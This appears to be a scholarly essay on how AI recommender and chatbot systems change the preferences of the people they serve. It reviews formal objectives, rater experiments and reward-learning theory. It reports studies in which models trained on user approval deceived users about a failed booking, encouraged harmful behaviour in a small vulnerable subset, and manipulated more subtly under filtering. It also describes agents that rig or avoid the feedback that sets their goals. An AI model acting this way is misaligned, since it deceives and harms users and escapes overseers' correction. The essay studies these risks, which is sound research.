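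Another example is harder for a defender of this objective to accept. A person in one state scores doing nothing at 5 and influence at 0. In the other state, which the influence produces, she scores them at 25 and 20. In both states she would rather the system did nothing, yet over three steps a real-time system would influence her twice and then stop, for a total of 0 + 20 + 25 = 45 instead of the 15 from doing nothing throughout. It goes against her preference in both states because she scores everything higher in the second.

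The final objective scores the whole period by the taste Mara ends up with. The rationale is that people's judgments often improve with experience, which is also the reason for consulting Mill's competent judges. This objective counts her trained preference in both cases, and it favors training even when the system looks only one year ahead. A year of quartets scores 9, because Mara judges it with her trained taste even though she was still learning at the time, while a year of pop scores 5. The teacher who tells Mara she'll be glad she took the lessons reasons the same way. Bob's system would likewise show him the videos with a horizon of one. Carroll and colleagues think that ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles this objective, because people judge the answers after reading them.

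### Why freezing the first preferences fails

Engineers might try to remove the incentive to change Mara's preferences by using the reward function she has on the day she starts, whatever she later comes to want. This initial objective resembles Harsanyi's restriction to present preferences, with the present fixed at the first day, and it is consistent with Barry's point that satisfying a want is no reason to create it. A system with this objective leaves Mara to her pop concerts, because two years of quartets are worth only 4 by her initial preferences. It would still do so even if a friend taught her to love quartets in the meantime.

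Using first-day preferences also makes the result depend on when that day is. If Mara installs the system after her year on the app, her first-day preferences favor clips, at 9 against 4. The system will serve her clips and has an incentive to keep her from losing her taste for them. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. If a conspiracy theorist starts using Bob's system and later has doubts, it will show him videos to restore his belief. Retraining the reward model every few months may not help, because a person whose preferences the system has preserved will express them again. Similarly, a therapy chatbot that learns its reward function from Charlie while he endorses unhealthy ways of thinking will encourage them even after he would have begun to question them.

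A system that ignores all later preferences can still have a reason to change them, as Carroll and colleagues show with an example adapted from Derek Parfit. A man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He hasn't started, but his AI assistant could motivate him. If he does become a poet, he will hate it and score each step of that life at −10.

The policy that best satisfies Derek's initial preferences is to push him into poetry and keep him there. As a side effect, this turns him into someone who doesn't want to be a poet, but the system keeps encouraging him because it counts only his initial preferences. It would do the same however miserable he was as a poet, so the outcome could be arbitrarily bad by his later preferences.

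Carroll and colleagues mark this behaviour as undesirable, which isn't obvious at first. Derek knew that poetry might make him unhappy and wanted it anyway, and Voorhoeve's artist had a similar commitment. A good friend might well encourage Derek to try, but would also listen when he said, after some years, that he wanted to stop. The initial objective doesn't allow for that change of mind.

### Judging by what she would have become

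The natural-shift objective lets preferences develop, but counts only those a person would have had without the system. It is closest to the view that a preference's origin decides whether it counts. If Mara would have gone on preferring pop, the system leaves her with pop. If there was a 60% chance that she would have picked up the taste for quartets from friends by the third year anyway, a third year of quartets scores 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 9 = 6.2 and a year of pop scores 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.4, so the system should choose quartets. Quartets score higher whenever that chance is above 3/8.

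This approach treats whatever would have happened anyway as legitimate. If a rival app would have given Mara the same craving for clips, her system should now serve them. The approach also leaves out the changes people hire teachers for, since teachers are meant to take pupils somewhere they wouldn't have reached by themselves. And it doesn't prevent influence. Assuming Derek would have kept his ambition if left alone, the system still pushes him into poetry.

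The constrained real-time objective therefore prohibits influence outright. The system picks the policy that Mara likes best as she goes along, from among those that leave her preferences to develop exactly as they would have anyway. It can find her better pop concerts, provided they don't change her taste, and it can play her quartets if she comes to love them by some other route. It can't train her, so the objective rules out the teacher as well as the app. It also can't give Derek the push he wants. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only policy left is to do nothing. This ban is stricter than any of the philosophers' objections to a preference's origin, since Elster and Colburn each wanted to distinguish bad influences from harmless ones.

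### Looking less far ahead

A myopic system maximises Mara's score for the current step and ignores later steps. It would never start her on quartets, because they score 2 and the alternative scores 5, but it would play them every night if someone else had already trained her to prefer them. It would treat clips the same way.

A myopic system has no reason to invest in changing somebody, but a theorem in Carroll and colleagues' paper shows that a system with a longer horizon can have one. Suppose a person has two possible reward functions, the effect of every action is certain, and one action permanently switches her from the first function to the second. If the best long-run average real-time score per step is higher after changing her than without changing her, then for a long enough horizon every optimal real-time policy will change her.

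The system overrides Mara because changing her causes a one-off loss, while the benefit grows with every step. She loses 3 points in her first year of quartets and gains 4 in each later year, so training comes out ahead from the second year. If she hated the first year so much that she scored it −100, the loss would be 105 points, and training would come out ahead from the twenty-eighth year, with a total of 143 points against 140 without training. A stronger objection from untrained Mara delays the override, but no finite objection prevents it.

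A short horizon also creates bad incentives. Clickbait attracts a reader now but erodes her trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a longer horizon could reward a system for addicting the reader. And if clips had been worth 6 to Mara on the first evening instead of 2, a myopic system would have shown her clips instead of pop, and so trained her without considering the future.

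There also isn't always a single threshold horizon above which influence scores higher. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which a person scores each step 1 if left alone. If the system influences her, the first two steps score −10 each, and later steps score 9, 8, 7 and so on. Influencing her gives a higher total at horizons from 6 to 15 steps and at no others. Engineers who tested such a system at horizons of 5 and 20 would find nothing wrong.

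It can also be hard to know whether a system is myopic. In 2016 YouTube chose each recommendation by how long it predicted the user's whole session would last. A system like this makes one decision at a time, but its prediction covers the rest of the session. Carroll and colleagues argue that if engineers keep retraining it on the sessions it produces, and its predictions are accurate enough, it will eventually behave like a system that plans ahead. They add that real platforms are more complicated.

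### Choosing a judge, or asking all of them

Engineers could also choose a standard directly, rather than selecting preferences by when a person holds them. The privileged objective scores everything by a single reward function that somebody has decided is the right one. If that function reflects the preferences a person would have if fully informed, the objective resembles Railton's ideal adviser, except that Railton asked what the adviser would want for her actual self. Carroll and colleagues place in this category the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should aim at what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. If engineers choose a reward function because the things it favours are worth wanting, the objective fits the view that a preference's content determines whether it should count.

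This is the only one of the eight objectives that can distinguish between Mara's two years. Engineers could privilege trained Mara's reward function for quartets and untrained Mara's for clips. The system would then train her to like quartets, with a score of 18 against 8, and keep her away from clips, with a score of 4 against 10. But the engineers must first decide that the quartets cultivate her taste and the clips distort it, and the formula only applies that decision. Privileging a state's reward function also doesn't guarantee that the person will end up in that state, since privileging the ambitious Derek still produces the reluctant poet.

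Carroll and colleagues' own proposal is to consult every reward function the person could come to have. Write $EU_\theta(\pi)$ for the expected total score of a policy $\pi$ by the reward function $R_\theta$. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta$$

Doing nothing always passes this test, so the system must also choose a policy that is Pareto efficient among those that pass, meaning that no other passing policy scores higher by one reward function without scoring lower by another. This resembles Bernheim and Rangel's method, which ranks one option above another only when a person's choices never conflict.

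The objective does allow some influence. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and the system can persuade Taylor to choose either. The future cook and the future teacher would each prefer their own career, but both would agree with the present Taylor that staying undecided is worst, so the system may push in either direction.

Mara's selves don't agree in this way. Trained Mara scores two years of quartets at 18 and two years of pop at 8, but untrained Mara scores them at 4 and 10. Untrained Mara's objection is enough to rule out both the lessons and the app. But if Mara installs the system after her training and her old taste can't return, the system can consult only trained Mara. It may then give her quartets or clips, depending on which training she had. Like the initial objective, this one protects the preferences the person has when the system starts.

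Untrained Mara might be less of an obstacle if her score reflected what she thinks of becoming a different listener. If she admires serious listeners, as supposed earlier, she would value life as one at 7 a year and life as a clip-watcher at 1. Two years of lessons would then be worth 14 to her, which is more than 10, so both selves would approve. Two years of clips would be worth only 2, and she would veto them. The reward functions Carroll and colleagues use can't express such higher-order preferences directly, because they score what the system does and not the change from one reward function to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding these preferences, which would be an improvement, although training can shape them too.

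### What the eight failures establish

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks causing influence that people wouldn't want or is too cautious to be very useful. They describe a choice between adding value only where nobody could object, which may mean doing nothing, and making contested judgments about which kinds of influence are acceptable.

Their comparison of the eight objectives doesn't prove that no better one exists. Each failure rests on a small invented example and on their opinion of what the system should have done, and they say that readers may disagree. For instance, they leave open whether the trainer should nudge Diana. A ninth objective could average the scores of Mara's selves with Pettigrew's weights, but somebody would have to choose the weights. The argument from Bob and the music tutor is more general because it applies to any objective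 that depends only on the formal structure.

Carroll and colleagues' conclusion is stronger because they assume that the system knows every reward function a person could have and how each action would change her. Real systems have to guess at both. Better guesses would improve their predictions, but the systems would still need to know whose reward function to use. Even so, Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count.

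Kanwal and Tran reply that the unanimous objective would often recommend doing nothing in real situations. They regard influence on preferences as natural and unavoidable, so they want to govern it. Their model represents a person's beliefs and preferences separately, whereas Carroll and colleagues combined them. The system pursues its best estimate of her well-being within several constraints. One is that factual errors in the beliefs behind her preferences shouldn't be expected to grow. Another is that she shouldn't be too dissatisfied in hindsight with how things went, judged by the preferences she ends up with.

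The constraint on beliefs is sensible and would rule out some ways of soothing Alice. The backward-looking constraint has the same weakness as the final objective.

Kanwal and Tran also limit how far a system may move someone's preferences from a baseline, which isn't always inaction. In education, they suggest, one might compare an AI tutor with a human one. If an AI tutor raises Mara's valuation of quartets from 2 to 9, it has moved it by 7 points compared with doing nothing, but not at all compared with a human teacher who would have done the same. The comparison with a human teacher seems right for a tutor, but the company behind the app could ask for a comparison with other apps. Kanwal and Tran leave open the choice of baseline and the size of the limits, though they accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when someone's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination.

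*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) studies the problem in a population rather than a single user. It examines how the strength of a system's alignment interacts with changes in the environment, the structure of people's social connections and the differences between people. In a population, the no-action baseline is even harder to identify, because Mara's tastes without the app would depend partly on friends who use it.

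Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who include Carroll, propose that a general assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, and that a system with a narrower job should meet the standards of that job. They want the people a system affects to negotiate these standards, which would replace the search for the right reward function. Such standards could distinguish between Mara's two years even though her scores can't, because we already expect a music teacher to change a pupil's taste and to stop if the pupil is getting nothing from it. We have no comparable agreement about how an app that picks videos should treat its viewers.

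## How giving feedback changes raters and users

The eight objectives assume that a system already knows what Mara wants. In practice, engineers have to ask her or watch what she chooses, and this may change what they record. Lambert claimed that preferences drift during and after labelling but gave no figures. Several recent experiments provide some, though they measure different things. If Mara rates a quartet higher than she did last month, she may want it more, she may have learned something about it, or she may want it as much as before but have a new idea of what the rating is for.

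### Teaching raters to choose by a formula

Engineers who use a formula like Bradley-Terry infer the wrong reward function if people don't choose in the way it assumes. The usual remedy is a better formula, but Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change people's choices to fit the existing one.

Their participants learned a computer game in which a van drives around a grid. Each move loses a point, a coin gains one, reaching the destination gains 50 and hitting a sheep loses 50. Participants then chose between pairs of short routes. Under one formula, people compare the points collected along each route. Under another, they compare how far each route falls short of the best possible play, which the researchers call *regret*.

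These rules can disagree. Suppose two routes start 7 moves from the destination, each lasts 3 moves, and the van can collect each coin only once. Route A picks up two coins but ends 8 moves away, while route B picks up none and ends 4 moves away. A has −3 + 2 = −1 points so far and B has −3, so A is ahead by 2. But if the van then drives straight to the destination, A finishes with −1 − 8 + 50 = 41 and B with −3 − 4 + 50 = 43, so B was the better play by 2 points. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a rater who counts points so far picks A with probability 0.88, and one who goes by regret picks A with probability 0.12.

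In the first experiment, the researchers showed each route's points or its regret beside the picture, without telling people to use that information. In the second, they taught people one of the rules, corrected their practice answers and then gave them 50 new pairs. A variant of this experiment taught the rule in the van game and tested it in a different game set in space. In another experiment, they changed only the wording of the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" and the other groups saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

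The table gives the percentage of choices that agreed with the rule the researchers were promoting.

| Intervention | Rule promoted | Control group | Influenced group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the figure | Points so far | 48.6 | 75.3 |
| | Regret | 55.9 | 75.8 |
| Training | Points so far | 53.7 | 75.5 |
| | Regret | 68.8 | 75.4 |
| Training, then a new game | Points so far | 60.0 | 86.3 |
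| | Regret | 72.9 | 72.6 |
| Rewording the question | Points so far | 54.8 | 65.2 |
| | Regret | 69.9 | 68.7 |

Displaying the figures and training people both worked in the original game. Training in the points rule carried over to the new game, but training in regret did not, perhaps because calculating regret tired people out. Rewording the question had a reliable effect only for the points rule. A further experiment added tunnels that moved the van to a random place. Neither new wording reliably had its intended effect there, but one significantly shifted choices toward a rule it wasn't meant to promote.

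The first experiment had about 40 people in each group, but the others had only nine or ten. The researchers also removed many people for failing a comprehension test or making a choice that suggested they weren't paying attention. In the training experiment, they removed 9 of 19 people from the control group, 9 of 19 from the points group and 1 of 11 from the regret group. Because the regret group lost a much smaller share, the people who remained in it may differ from those in the other groups, despite random assignment. This makes the regret result less certain than it appears in the table.

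### Whether only the answers changed

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that they changed how people express their preferences without changing the underlying reward function. In their experiments, that function is the game's scoring rule, which they had taught to everyone. People took the comprehension test after making their choices, so those who passed still knew the rule. The researchers also point out that if an intervention had only taught people the scoring better, that group's choices should have fitted both formulas best, and they didn't. Both points concern what people understood, but someone can know exactly what a coin is worth in the game and still have started to care about coins more than the score warrants.

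A single choice can't show whether a rater has changed how she judges routes or what she values. If she used to pick route B and now picks A, she may have switched from judging by regret to judging by the points earned so far. Or she may still judge by regret but now value each coin at 3 instead of 1. Route A then finishes at 45 and B at 43, and she picks A with the same probability of 0.88.

Many pairs of routes can better distinguish a new liking for coins from a change in the rule people use to judge routes. When neither route has coins, someone who has come to like coins still prefers the one that heads for the destination, while someone who counts only the points earned so far is indifferent. In the groups that saw or learned the points rule, the van's final position influenced choices much less than in the control groups, which fits a change of rule better than a new liking for coins.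 However, the data couldn't have revealed every change in what people wanted. The researchers removed anyone who ever preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one, so if the training had made someone want to hit sheep, the researchers would have treated that preference as inattention.

The best evidence for their claim comes from a survey question that asked people in the training experiment how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The average was 4.2 for the points rule and 6.3 for the regret rule, so the points group often followed a rule it didn't accept. This is less surprising given that the researchers had asked that group which path had "the highest score so far", a question people can answer correctly without preferring the path. For the points rule, the training experiment mostly shows a change in what people reported. The regret group may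 have come to accept its rule or may have accepted it all along, since the control group's choices already agreed with regret 69% of the time.

A more direct test would be to ask the trained raters afterwards, "Which path do you prefer?" and to let them drive the van themselves. If training had changed only their reports, their answers and driving should look like the control group's.

### When people know they are training an AI

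People also change their answers without any training if they know what the answers are for. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies using the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the split, neither gets anything. Participants who were told that their decisions would train an AI to make proposals adjusted their behaviour to appear fairer, according to WashU, the researchers' university.

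This looks like people changing what they report for a purpose. Mara might similarly rate quartets above her own liking for them if she thought her ratings would train an app for children. But WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* reports that the behaviour continued after it no longer served that purpose, which Kool relates to habit formation. If so, a changed report can become a disposition, which would be a changed preference in the behavioural sense of "desire" that Heathwood describes. The researchers didn't ask people about their motives, and Kool allows that the game may just have brought out a tendency to reject unfair offers.

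Telling people about the training may therefore affect the data. A follow-up paper, *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), notes that privacy rules increasingly require companies to disclose AI training and get consent, and that the people who consent may differ from those who refuse.

### Answers without a settled preference

All of this assumes that the rater already had a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many ratings don't record one. It draws on a 1964 study by Philip Converse, who found that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question again months later.

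Ghafouri and colleagues searched two collections of ratings for pairs of similar items rated by the same person. They called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PRISM, which contains ratings of chatbot replies, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, which contains ratings of how harmful requests are, 240 of 673 pairs (36%) were inconsistent. However, the researchers judged one request more harmful than the other in 392 of the PluriHarms pairs, so those scores should have differed somewhat. Of the other 281 pairs, where both requests meant the same thing, 29% had scores more than 15 points apart. One PRISM rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. A PluriHarms rater gave 100 to one request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to another that meant the same thing.

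The researchers then examined 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt, reply and model were identical. They classed 25 as ratings with no preference behind them, 14 as preferences made up on the spot, 4 as mistakes in doing the task and 1 as a real but unsettled preference. These proportions don't apply to ratings in general, since the researchers chose the cases for their inconsistency. The classification also depends on their judgment of whether an item gives anyone a basis for a preference. They assume that a greeting doesn't, though a person might have found it friendly one day and irritating another.

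Removing the inconsistent raters from PluriHarms reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. For example, if five raters split 3–2 for "harmless" and two of those three are inconsistent, removing them leaves a 2–1 majority for "harmful". Removing raters at random would also reverse some close votes, so inconsistency may not account for the whole 18.6%. But removing the inconsistent raters also shifted the results toward "harmful", since the more consistent half of the raters scored requests about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half.

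The consistent raters were not necessarily right. A rater who gives nearly every request 100 will look consistent because her scores have little room to vary. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters produces a better reward model. Their result shows that the labels depend heavily on whose answers engineers keep. It is evidence that raters' reports are unstable, not that their preferences changed.

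A reward model can't detect this instability from the choices alone. If a rater picks answer A over answer B three times in four, the Bradley-Terry formula puts their scores ln 3, or about 1.1, apart. That is right if she mildly prefers A. But the formula gives the same gap if she has no preference and usually picks whichever answer is at the top, and A is usually there.

Unstable answers also make it harder to say that training overrode a preference. Suppose that before the guided year Mara had valued a quartet at 2 one Sunday, 6 the next and 1 the week after. Then her teacher helped her form her first settled opinion of quartets rather than overturning a low one. If her first answers about clips were equally arbitrary, we couldn't object that the app overrode an earlier preference either, though we could still call her new taste distorted for some other reason. A system that tried to protect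 her first-day preferences would only preserve whichever number she happened to give that day.

Most pairs in both collections were consistent, though, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. The practical lesson is to ask people more than once before training starts and compare them with others who don't get the training.

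### Liking a chatbot less and wanting it more

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) compared warmer and colder versions of a language model, made by altering its internal activity by set amounts. The warm versions expressed emotion, talked about themselves and tried to build a relationship with users, while the cold ones were formal and avoided building one. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions: two warm, two cold and one unaltered. Participants talked to their assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, some about personal matters and others about politics.

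The study relies on a distinction from addiction research between *liking*, the pleasure someone gets from an activity, and *wanting*, the drive to seek it out. A smoker, for example, can crave cigarettes he no longer enjoys. The table shows how much higher people scored, on scales from 0 to 100, with the warm versions than with the cold ones.

| Measure | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was, first session | 11 |
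| How engaging the AI was, twentieth session | 4 |
| How helpful the AI was, whole month | 0.2 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | 5.8 |
| Belief that AI really is conscious and has feelings | 4.9 |

The warm versions lost most of their advantage in engagement, partly because people tired of them and partly because people came to like the cold versions more. Yet after four weeks, people who had used the warm versions were more inclined to seek out AI companionship. In a separate study of 1,506 people who had only one session, the warm versions had no detectable effect on that inclination a month later.

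The evidence that wanting grew over the month is weaker. Sadness at the end of the week rose by about 2 points a week on average, and slightly faster with warmer versions, but most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues also report that 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. That figure means little by itself, because 25% would show this pattern if each person's liking and wanting rose or fell at random. The comparison between warm and cold versions is more informative. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern, though the statistical evidence was only moderately strong (one-sided p = 0.025).

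The answers about future companionship are the closest thing in these experiments to evidence of a changed preference. The researchers randomly assigned people to versions of the AI and asked the question before and after the month. But people were predicting how likely they were to seek AI companionship, and the researchers didn't check whether they did. The warm versions also changed people's beliefs. Someone who now thinks an AI may have feelings could seek its company for that reason, even if what she values in a companion hasn't changed. The experiment shows that both beliefs and intentions changed, but not how much of the change in intentions came from the change in beliefs.

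Heathwood's view suggests that if a person is increasingly disposed to open the chatbot but finds it less and less appealing, giving her more of it does her less good than we would infer from her behaviour. Over the month of conversations, warm versions of the chatbot had no discernible benefit for emotional or social health compared with cold ones.

Engineers who collect ratings after a single conversation would record the 11-point advantage and could train a model to be warmer than its users would want a month later. We can't tell whether rating the AI after every session affected anyone, because all the participants did.

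### Training on users' approval

The chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' experiment didn't learn from the people who used them. In an earlier study, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to get approval from its users, who were simulated by other language models.

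In one setting, a user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, and the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another, users in a therapy-like conversation wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved when the chatbot encouraged them. The chatbot learned to do so, even though it had started from a model with safety training.

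The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated therapy users respond this way and described those users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to recognise them and encouraged the harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A company that checked 50 random conversations would expect to find only one with such a user. Adding safety examples to the training helped little, and using another model to remove bad conversations sometimes led the chatbot to manipulate users more subtly.

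These experiments used simulated users, so no human preferences changed. In the booking case, the simulated user approves because of a false belief, so correcting the belief would correct the feedback. In the therapy case, the system is rewarded for something closer to serving a desire that some users already have. Williams and colleagues showed how a system can learn to exploit imperfect feedback, but their simulations can't show how many real people would give such feedback or how the conversations would affect their preferences.

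Nie, Guan and colleagues at Meta (2026) have since reported results from real users. *CharacterFlywheel* describes 15 successive versions of a model for AI characters that people can chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers wanted to increase engagement. Trained annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, and reward models learned from these rankings. The researchers also predicted from users' behaviour whether a reply would get a thumbs-up or keep the conversation going, and used those predictions to choose training examples. They tested eight versions by giving randomly chosen users either the new model or a baseline for seven days. Seven of the eight increased engagement, by up to 8.8% on a measure of its breadth and 19.4% on a measure of its depth.

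These changes in behaviour don't show whether anyone's preferences changed. People would also use a chatbot more if it suited the tastes they already had. Seven days may also be too short to detect the decline in liking that Kirk and colleagues found. At the rates they measured, the warm versions' lead in engagement would fall only from 11 points to about 9.6 by the fifth session, so a company that tested a warm model for a week would see little of the decline.

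Nie and colleagues treat users' reactions as too noisy to be the main reward, and say it is still an open question how to use them well in reinforcement learning. Their method therefore differs from the one Williams and colleagues simulated, so their results neither confirm nor rule out the targeting of vulnerable users.

A longer version of Meta's test could show whether using a chatbot changes what people want from one. The company could randomly assign users to keep the old model or switch to the new one for several months, then let both groups try each model for a week and choose one. If the group that switched chose the new model more often than the other group did, their months with it would have changed their choices. Asking both groups how much they enjoy each model and what they believe about it would help explain why.

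## How a reward model could tell cultivated preferences from distorted ones

A months-long experiment could show that a chatbot had changed what people want, but engineers would still have to decide whether to serve the new preference. A reward model that learns only from choices can't help them decide, because Mara's choices follow the same pattern after either year.

Along with each comparison, engineers could give the reward model a record of what Mara asked for beforehand, what she knew about the training, and what she enjoyed and chose later. The model could then score the same clip differently for people with different records. To learn how, it would need examples already labelled cultivated or distorted. People would still have to make that judgment first, but the extra records would give them better grounds for it.

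Six signals seem worth recording.

| Signal | Where it comes from | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| She wanted the training beforehand | The view that origin decides | Her request, before the training starts |
| The preference survives learning how it arose | Harsanyi's informed preferences and Colburn's test of origin | Her choices before and after someone explains the training to her |
| It persists once exposure stops | Elster's contrast between adapting and learning | Her choices after some months without it |
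| Liking keeps pace with wanting | Heathwood's version of the view that present preferences decide | Her enjoyment, separately from how often she chooses it |
| People without the same exposure can see its point | The view that content decides | The opinions of people with other tastes |
| The change did not merely make her cheaper to please | Barry's objection to creating wants in order to satisfy them | What it costs to satisfy her before and after, and what else she gained |

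### Her request, and her reaction to the explanation

Suppose Mara went to the teacher hoping to learn to love quartets, but installed the app for something to watch. She asked for the first change of taste but not the second, so a record of her requests would distinguish the two years. The record would not distinguish them if she had installed the app to find out what her friends saw in it.

This signal fails for someone who had no wish to like Haydn but came to like him after his aunt dragged him to a recital. Few people would call his taste distorted. A system can also create the request itself. In its first week, an app could show Mara people she admires enjoying the clips and then ask whether she would like to become a fan. Her "yes" would come before most of the training but after the part that produced it. To prevent this, someone independent of the company would have to ask her before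 she first opened the app.

To test whether a preference survives an explanation, the company could tell a randomly chosen half of its users how often they had seen each kind of clip and who earned money from it. If, a month later, that half watched far fewer clips than the other half, the explanation would have undermined some people's taste. But in the hard case, Mara knows all this and still wants the clips. Her taste for quartets may also survive an honest account of her lessons, so both tastes may pass the test.

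Explaining where a taste came from can also spoil a good one. A man may learn that he loves opera largely because he first heard it with a woman who has since left him, and no longer be able to enjoy it. And if engineers reward a system for preferences that survive an explanation, they encourage it to produce stubborn ones. The system could get Mara to laugh at the app's critics before she reads them, or wait a year, until the habit has set, and then put the explanation in small print.

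### When the exposure stops

Suppose Mara takes a three-month break after either year, from the app in one case and from quartets in the other, and then values clips at 3 and quartets at 8. That result would favour the teacher, because her taste for quartets lasted and her taste for clips mostly didn't. A real test could favour the app instead, because listening is a skill that fades.

A lasting preference can also be a bad one. Some former smokers still crave a cigarette years after their last. Or a preference may last because the person has lost her alternatives. If the app filled every evening for a year, the friends Mara went to concerts with may have stopped calling, and she may go back to clips because she has nobody to go out with. A system rewarded for making preferences last would score well by isolating her, so the record should include what else she could have done with her evening.

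### Liking and wanting

Mara's values measure how much she wants something. Suppose she also rates her enjoyment out of ten, and her rating rises from 3 to 8 over the year of quartets but stays at 3 over the year of clips. Her preference for clips then fails the test, because she wants them far more than she did but doesn't enjoy them more. If she enjoys the clips as much as she wants them, both preferences pass. Kirk and colleagues' chatbot experiment gives some reason to look for gaps between wanting and enjoyment, although its evidence that wanting grew was weak.

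Some worthwhile activities would fail this test. A novelist may find writing more miserable with each book yet become more determined to write the next one, and engineers would probably be wrong to interpret that as addiction.

The company could also raise the ratings without making anyone's evening better. It could ask Mara for a rating just after the clip most likely to make her laugh, and never at one in the morning when she has been scrolling for three hours. Asking at random times would help if someone other than the company chose the times.

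### Whether outsiders can see the point

A panel of people who have never used the app or taken the lessons could hear Mara explain what she likes. They would need to understand why someone might want to spend an evening that way, but they wouldn't have to share her taste. Their opinions would be useful because neither the teacher nor the app had shaped them.

This signal may well favour the app, because most people can see the point of a joke within ten seconds, while a quartet may need a lot of explaining. Hardly anybody outside a branch of mathematics can see the beauty of its best proofs, and Mill argued for competent judges on the grounds that people without the experience can't judge. The panel is more useful when outsiders can see that something is wrong, as they might if Mara had given up sleep to watch clips.

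A system could pass by writing persuasive explanations for Mara to read out. It could also steer her toward tastes that are easy to explain, which would be a loss if the best things in music are hard to put into words.

### The cost of pleasing her

Suppose a pop concert costs $30 and Mara values it at 5 points, so each point costs $6. After the guided year, a $72 ticket to a quartet gives her 9 points at $8 each. After the app year, an evening of clips gives her 9 points for almost nothing. The teacher has raised the cost of pleasing her and the app has greatly lowered it, so the cost per point distinguishes the two years. That difference disappears if she mostly listens to quartets on free recordings. We would then have to ask what else she gained, such as being able to hear the viola.

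Becoming easier to satisfy can be an improvement. Most people would be glad for a perfectionist who learns in therapy to be content with ordinary work. But if the only recorded benefit is that he complains less, the signal counts as evidence that therapy distorted his preferences.

A company could profitably game this test by training Mara to want a premium subscription at $50 a month. She would then be more expensive to satisfy but no better off.

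All six signals are more trustworthy when an auditor measures them than when engineers reward the system for them, because rewarding a signal also rewards faking it. But even when no signal is rewarded, a system may drift toward preferences that are easy to satisfy, simply because it is learning what to pursue while already pursuing it.

### Rigging the lesson

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents in this position. It describes a *learning process* $\rho$ as a rule that takes the complete history $h$ of an agent's actions and observations and gives the probability of each reward function $R$.

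A process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change. Let $\xi$ be the agent's initial beliefs about which environment $\mu$ it is in. There must then be some rule $\eta$, linking environments to reward functions, such that for every $R$ and $h$

$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h, \xi)$$

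The history matters only as evidence about the environment.

A process is *unriggable* if the agent can't change the reward function it should expect to end up with. Write $e_\rho(h)$ for the average of the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after history $h$. Then, from any point $h_m$ in the history, the sum

$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h)$$

must be the same for every policy $\pi$. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable ones are influenceable.

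In their example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Becoming a banker is easier, so a child with that goal gets a reward of 10, while one who aims to be a doctor gets 1.

| What the child believes about the parents | Chance the mother says "banker" | Chance the father says "banker" | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, and both answers are equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | uninfluenceable |
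| They answer independently, and both answers are equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | riggable |

When the parents agree, asking either one reveals a fact. When they answer independently, the child can't improve the odds of hearing "banker", but if they happen to disagree, the goal still depends on which parent the child asks. If the child knows that they disagree, the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask. A child who wants the highest reward will ask the mother, even if asking her lowers the reward by a point for either career, because 10 − 1 = 9 is still more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice.

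They also simulated an agent that could avoid asking its parents which goal to pursue. Both parents would have said "doctor", and the agent's model reflected this. But until it asked one of them, it gave the two goals equal weight, so it went straight for the banker's money. It scored 4.9 by its own reckoning but −0.1 by the goal its parents would have given it. An app with a similar learning process could score well by its own measure if it never asked Mara whether she is glad of her new taste.

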